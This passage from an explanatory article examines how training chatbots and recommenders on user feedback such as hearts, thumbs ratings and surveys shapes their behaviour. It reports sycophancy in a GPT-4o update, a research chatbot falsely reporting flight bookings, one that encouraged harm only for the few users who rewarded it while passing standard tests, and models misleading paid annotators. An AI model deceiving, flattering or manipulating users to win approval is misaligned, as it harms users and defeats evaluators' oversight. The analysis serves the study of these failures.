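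The pool of tweets was small, and about half of it came from the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might get different results. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. In surveys, people may also report what they think they ought to want.

### Rewarding a chatbot for hearts

Meta trained a chatbot on approval in an experiment with heart reactions. Han and colleagues built a dataset of a million chatbot replies and raised the share with a heart from 0.1% to 10%, so that the reward model had enough positive examples. The model learned to predict well whether a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the heart rate in live tests.

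Han and colleagues separately tested how well a reward model learns without paired responses. They took a public set of human comparisons, kept one response from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at picking preferred responses than one trained on the pairs.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. All three also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained on annotators' judgements. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

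| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. It clearly fell, but the percentages mean little because a reward model's score has no natural zero.

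Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it did little to encourage accuracy. It also gave low scores to some valid refusals, a problem that WildReward reduced by correcting labels. Han and colleagues found that filtering out such examples helped only marginally, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

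The goodbyes arose because people often use a heart to close a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye when a user typed gibberish, then said it again after the next message. Both Meta versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The cheerful tone and the repeated goodbyes seem to be different kinds of failure. Users probably did give more hearts to cheerful replies, in which case the reward model predicted hearts correctly, and the question is whether developers should optimise for them. The repeated goodbyes look more like a prediction error. A goodbye often accompanies a heart when the user is leaving anyway, but it is unlikely to get one in the middle of a conversation. Training on reactions to the new replies could correct the goodbyes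 but would only reinforce the cheerful tone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*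 (2025), OpenAI said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The ratings were one likely cause among several. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report training a version of the update without the ratings.

OpenAI's pre-release checks failed to catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped to train the model, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault in that feedback, much as new skip-above pairs can't reveal that a ranking is reversed.

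*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that A/B testing is a form of training. If a company releases only the updates that keep more users, it selects for retention even if no reward model measures it. This pressure is much weaker than in Han and colleagues' experiments, which trained each chatbot for around 10,000 steps, whereas OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

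### Approval from people who lack the facts

People can also approve of something harmful because they don't know what happened. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulates a chatbot that tries to book a flight and gets an error the user can't see. The user tends to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot admits the error and a thumbs-up if it falsely reports success. The thumbs-up isn't impulsive, since almost anyone would be pleased to hear that their flight was booked. Asking for the rating after the trip would remove much of the problem.

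The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round they trained the chatbot to reply more like its best-rated replies and less like its worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations. Within a few rounds the chatbot was reporting false bookings. In other settings it encouraged drug use or theft when users wanted it to, played down the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

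In the therapy-like setting, the researchers also tested a version where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the details didn't describe the users as gullible. Average scores can hide such behaviour, and the chatbot's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training.

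Neither of the two remedies tested was reliable. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped making false booking reports but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

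The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their settings is unrealistic. The result for 2% of users is the most worrying, because only a few people need to give such feedback.

### Paid judges and real users

Pairwise human judgements can reward flattery too. Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, and found some evidence that training on human judgements contributes to this. It remained unclear how much of the tendency was present before that training. Wen and colleagues (2024) later found that such training can also lead models to mislead paid annotators into accepting wrong answers to factual and coding questions.

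Annotators are still harder to exploit than users in one respect. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas a user's messages reveal their opinions and weaknesses. Williams and colleagues point out that annotators lose this advantage when they judge their own conversations with the model.

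Real users notice things that hired judges miss. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the public's priorities. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped expose the sycophantic update within days, after it had passed OpenAI's own checks.

User behaviour also covers far more cases than any group of human raters could. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), from the antitrust case against Google, describes a system called Navboost, which aggregates query and click data. Google trains it on 13 months of data, an amount Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. The court found that user data directly improves quality at every stage of Google's search process. Executives from rival search engines testified that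 such data would help them most with rare queries, which paid raters are also least likely to have graded.

### Using judgements to correct behaviour

Behavioural data is plentiful and human judgements are more deliberate, so developers often combine them. According to the court, Google's RankEmbed ranking models rely on both search logs and scores from human raters. The logs cover 70 days, but the court redacted how much of them Google uses. RankEmbed used a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models did, yet produced better results, especially for rare queries. Some of the improvement must come from its design, which handles natural language well, so the improvement doesn't show how much the raters' scores contributed. The court ordered Google to share the click and query data behind RankEmbed with qualified competitors, but not the raters' scores, so those competitors will have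 to find their own way to correct the click data.

Meta uses surveys to correct its recommendations of short videos, called Reels. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company asks people in randomly chosen sessions to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. It collects thousands of answers a day, far too few to cover every user and video, so it trains a small additional model on top of its main one. The main model predicts behaviour, such as whether someone will like or share a video, and the small model learns which combinations of these predictions go with a good survey answer.

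Suppose people finish two kinds of video equally often but say that only one matches their interests. If they are also more likely to follow the creators of that kind, the small model can learn to favour it, even for people who have never answered a survey. If all of the model's inputs are the same for both kinds, the surveys can't help it tell them apart.

Meta compared this model with the rule it had previously used to guess people's interests:

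| Measure | Earlier rule | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of users' stated matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Social Media Today reported an improvement from 48.3% to more than 70%, which seems to compare the old method's precision with the new method's accuracy. All of these figures measure how well each method predicts survey answers, not the share of recommended Reels that match people's interests.

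The live results are better evidence that recommendations improved. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Ratings and engagement improved together, as the model by Kleinberg and colleagues allows. But a video can match someone's interests and still keep them watching for longer than they wanted, which Meta's survey question doesn't measure.

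Another survey measure from Meta comes closer. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues ask people whether they intend to return to the platform, a decision that the model assigns to the considered side. But people may intend to return out of habit.

Surveys also have selection bias, because some people are more likely to answer than others. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* deals with this problem in a large recommender system that ranks items by combining predicted satisfaction with predicted engagement. Meta gives more weight to answers from groups that its sample under-represents, much as a search engine gives more weight to clicks from ranks that few people see. This works if the people who answer are typical of their group. If dissatisfied people in every group tend to ignore the survey, the weighted average will still be too high.
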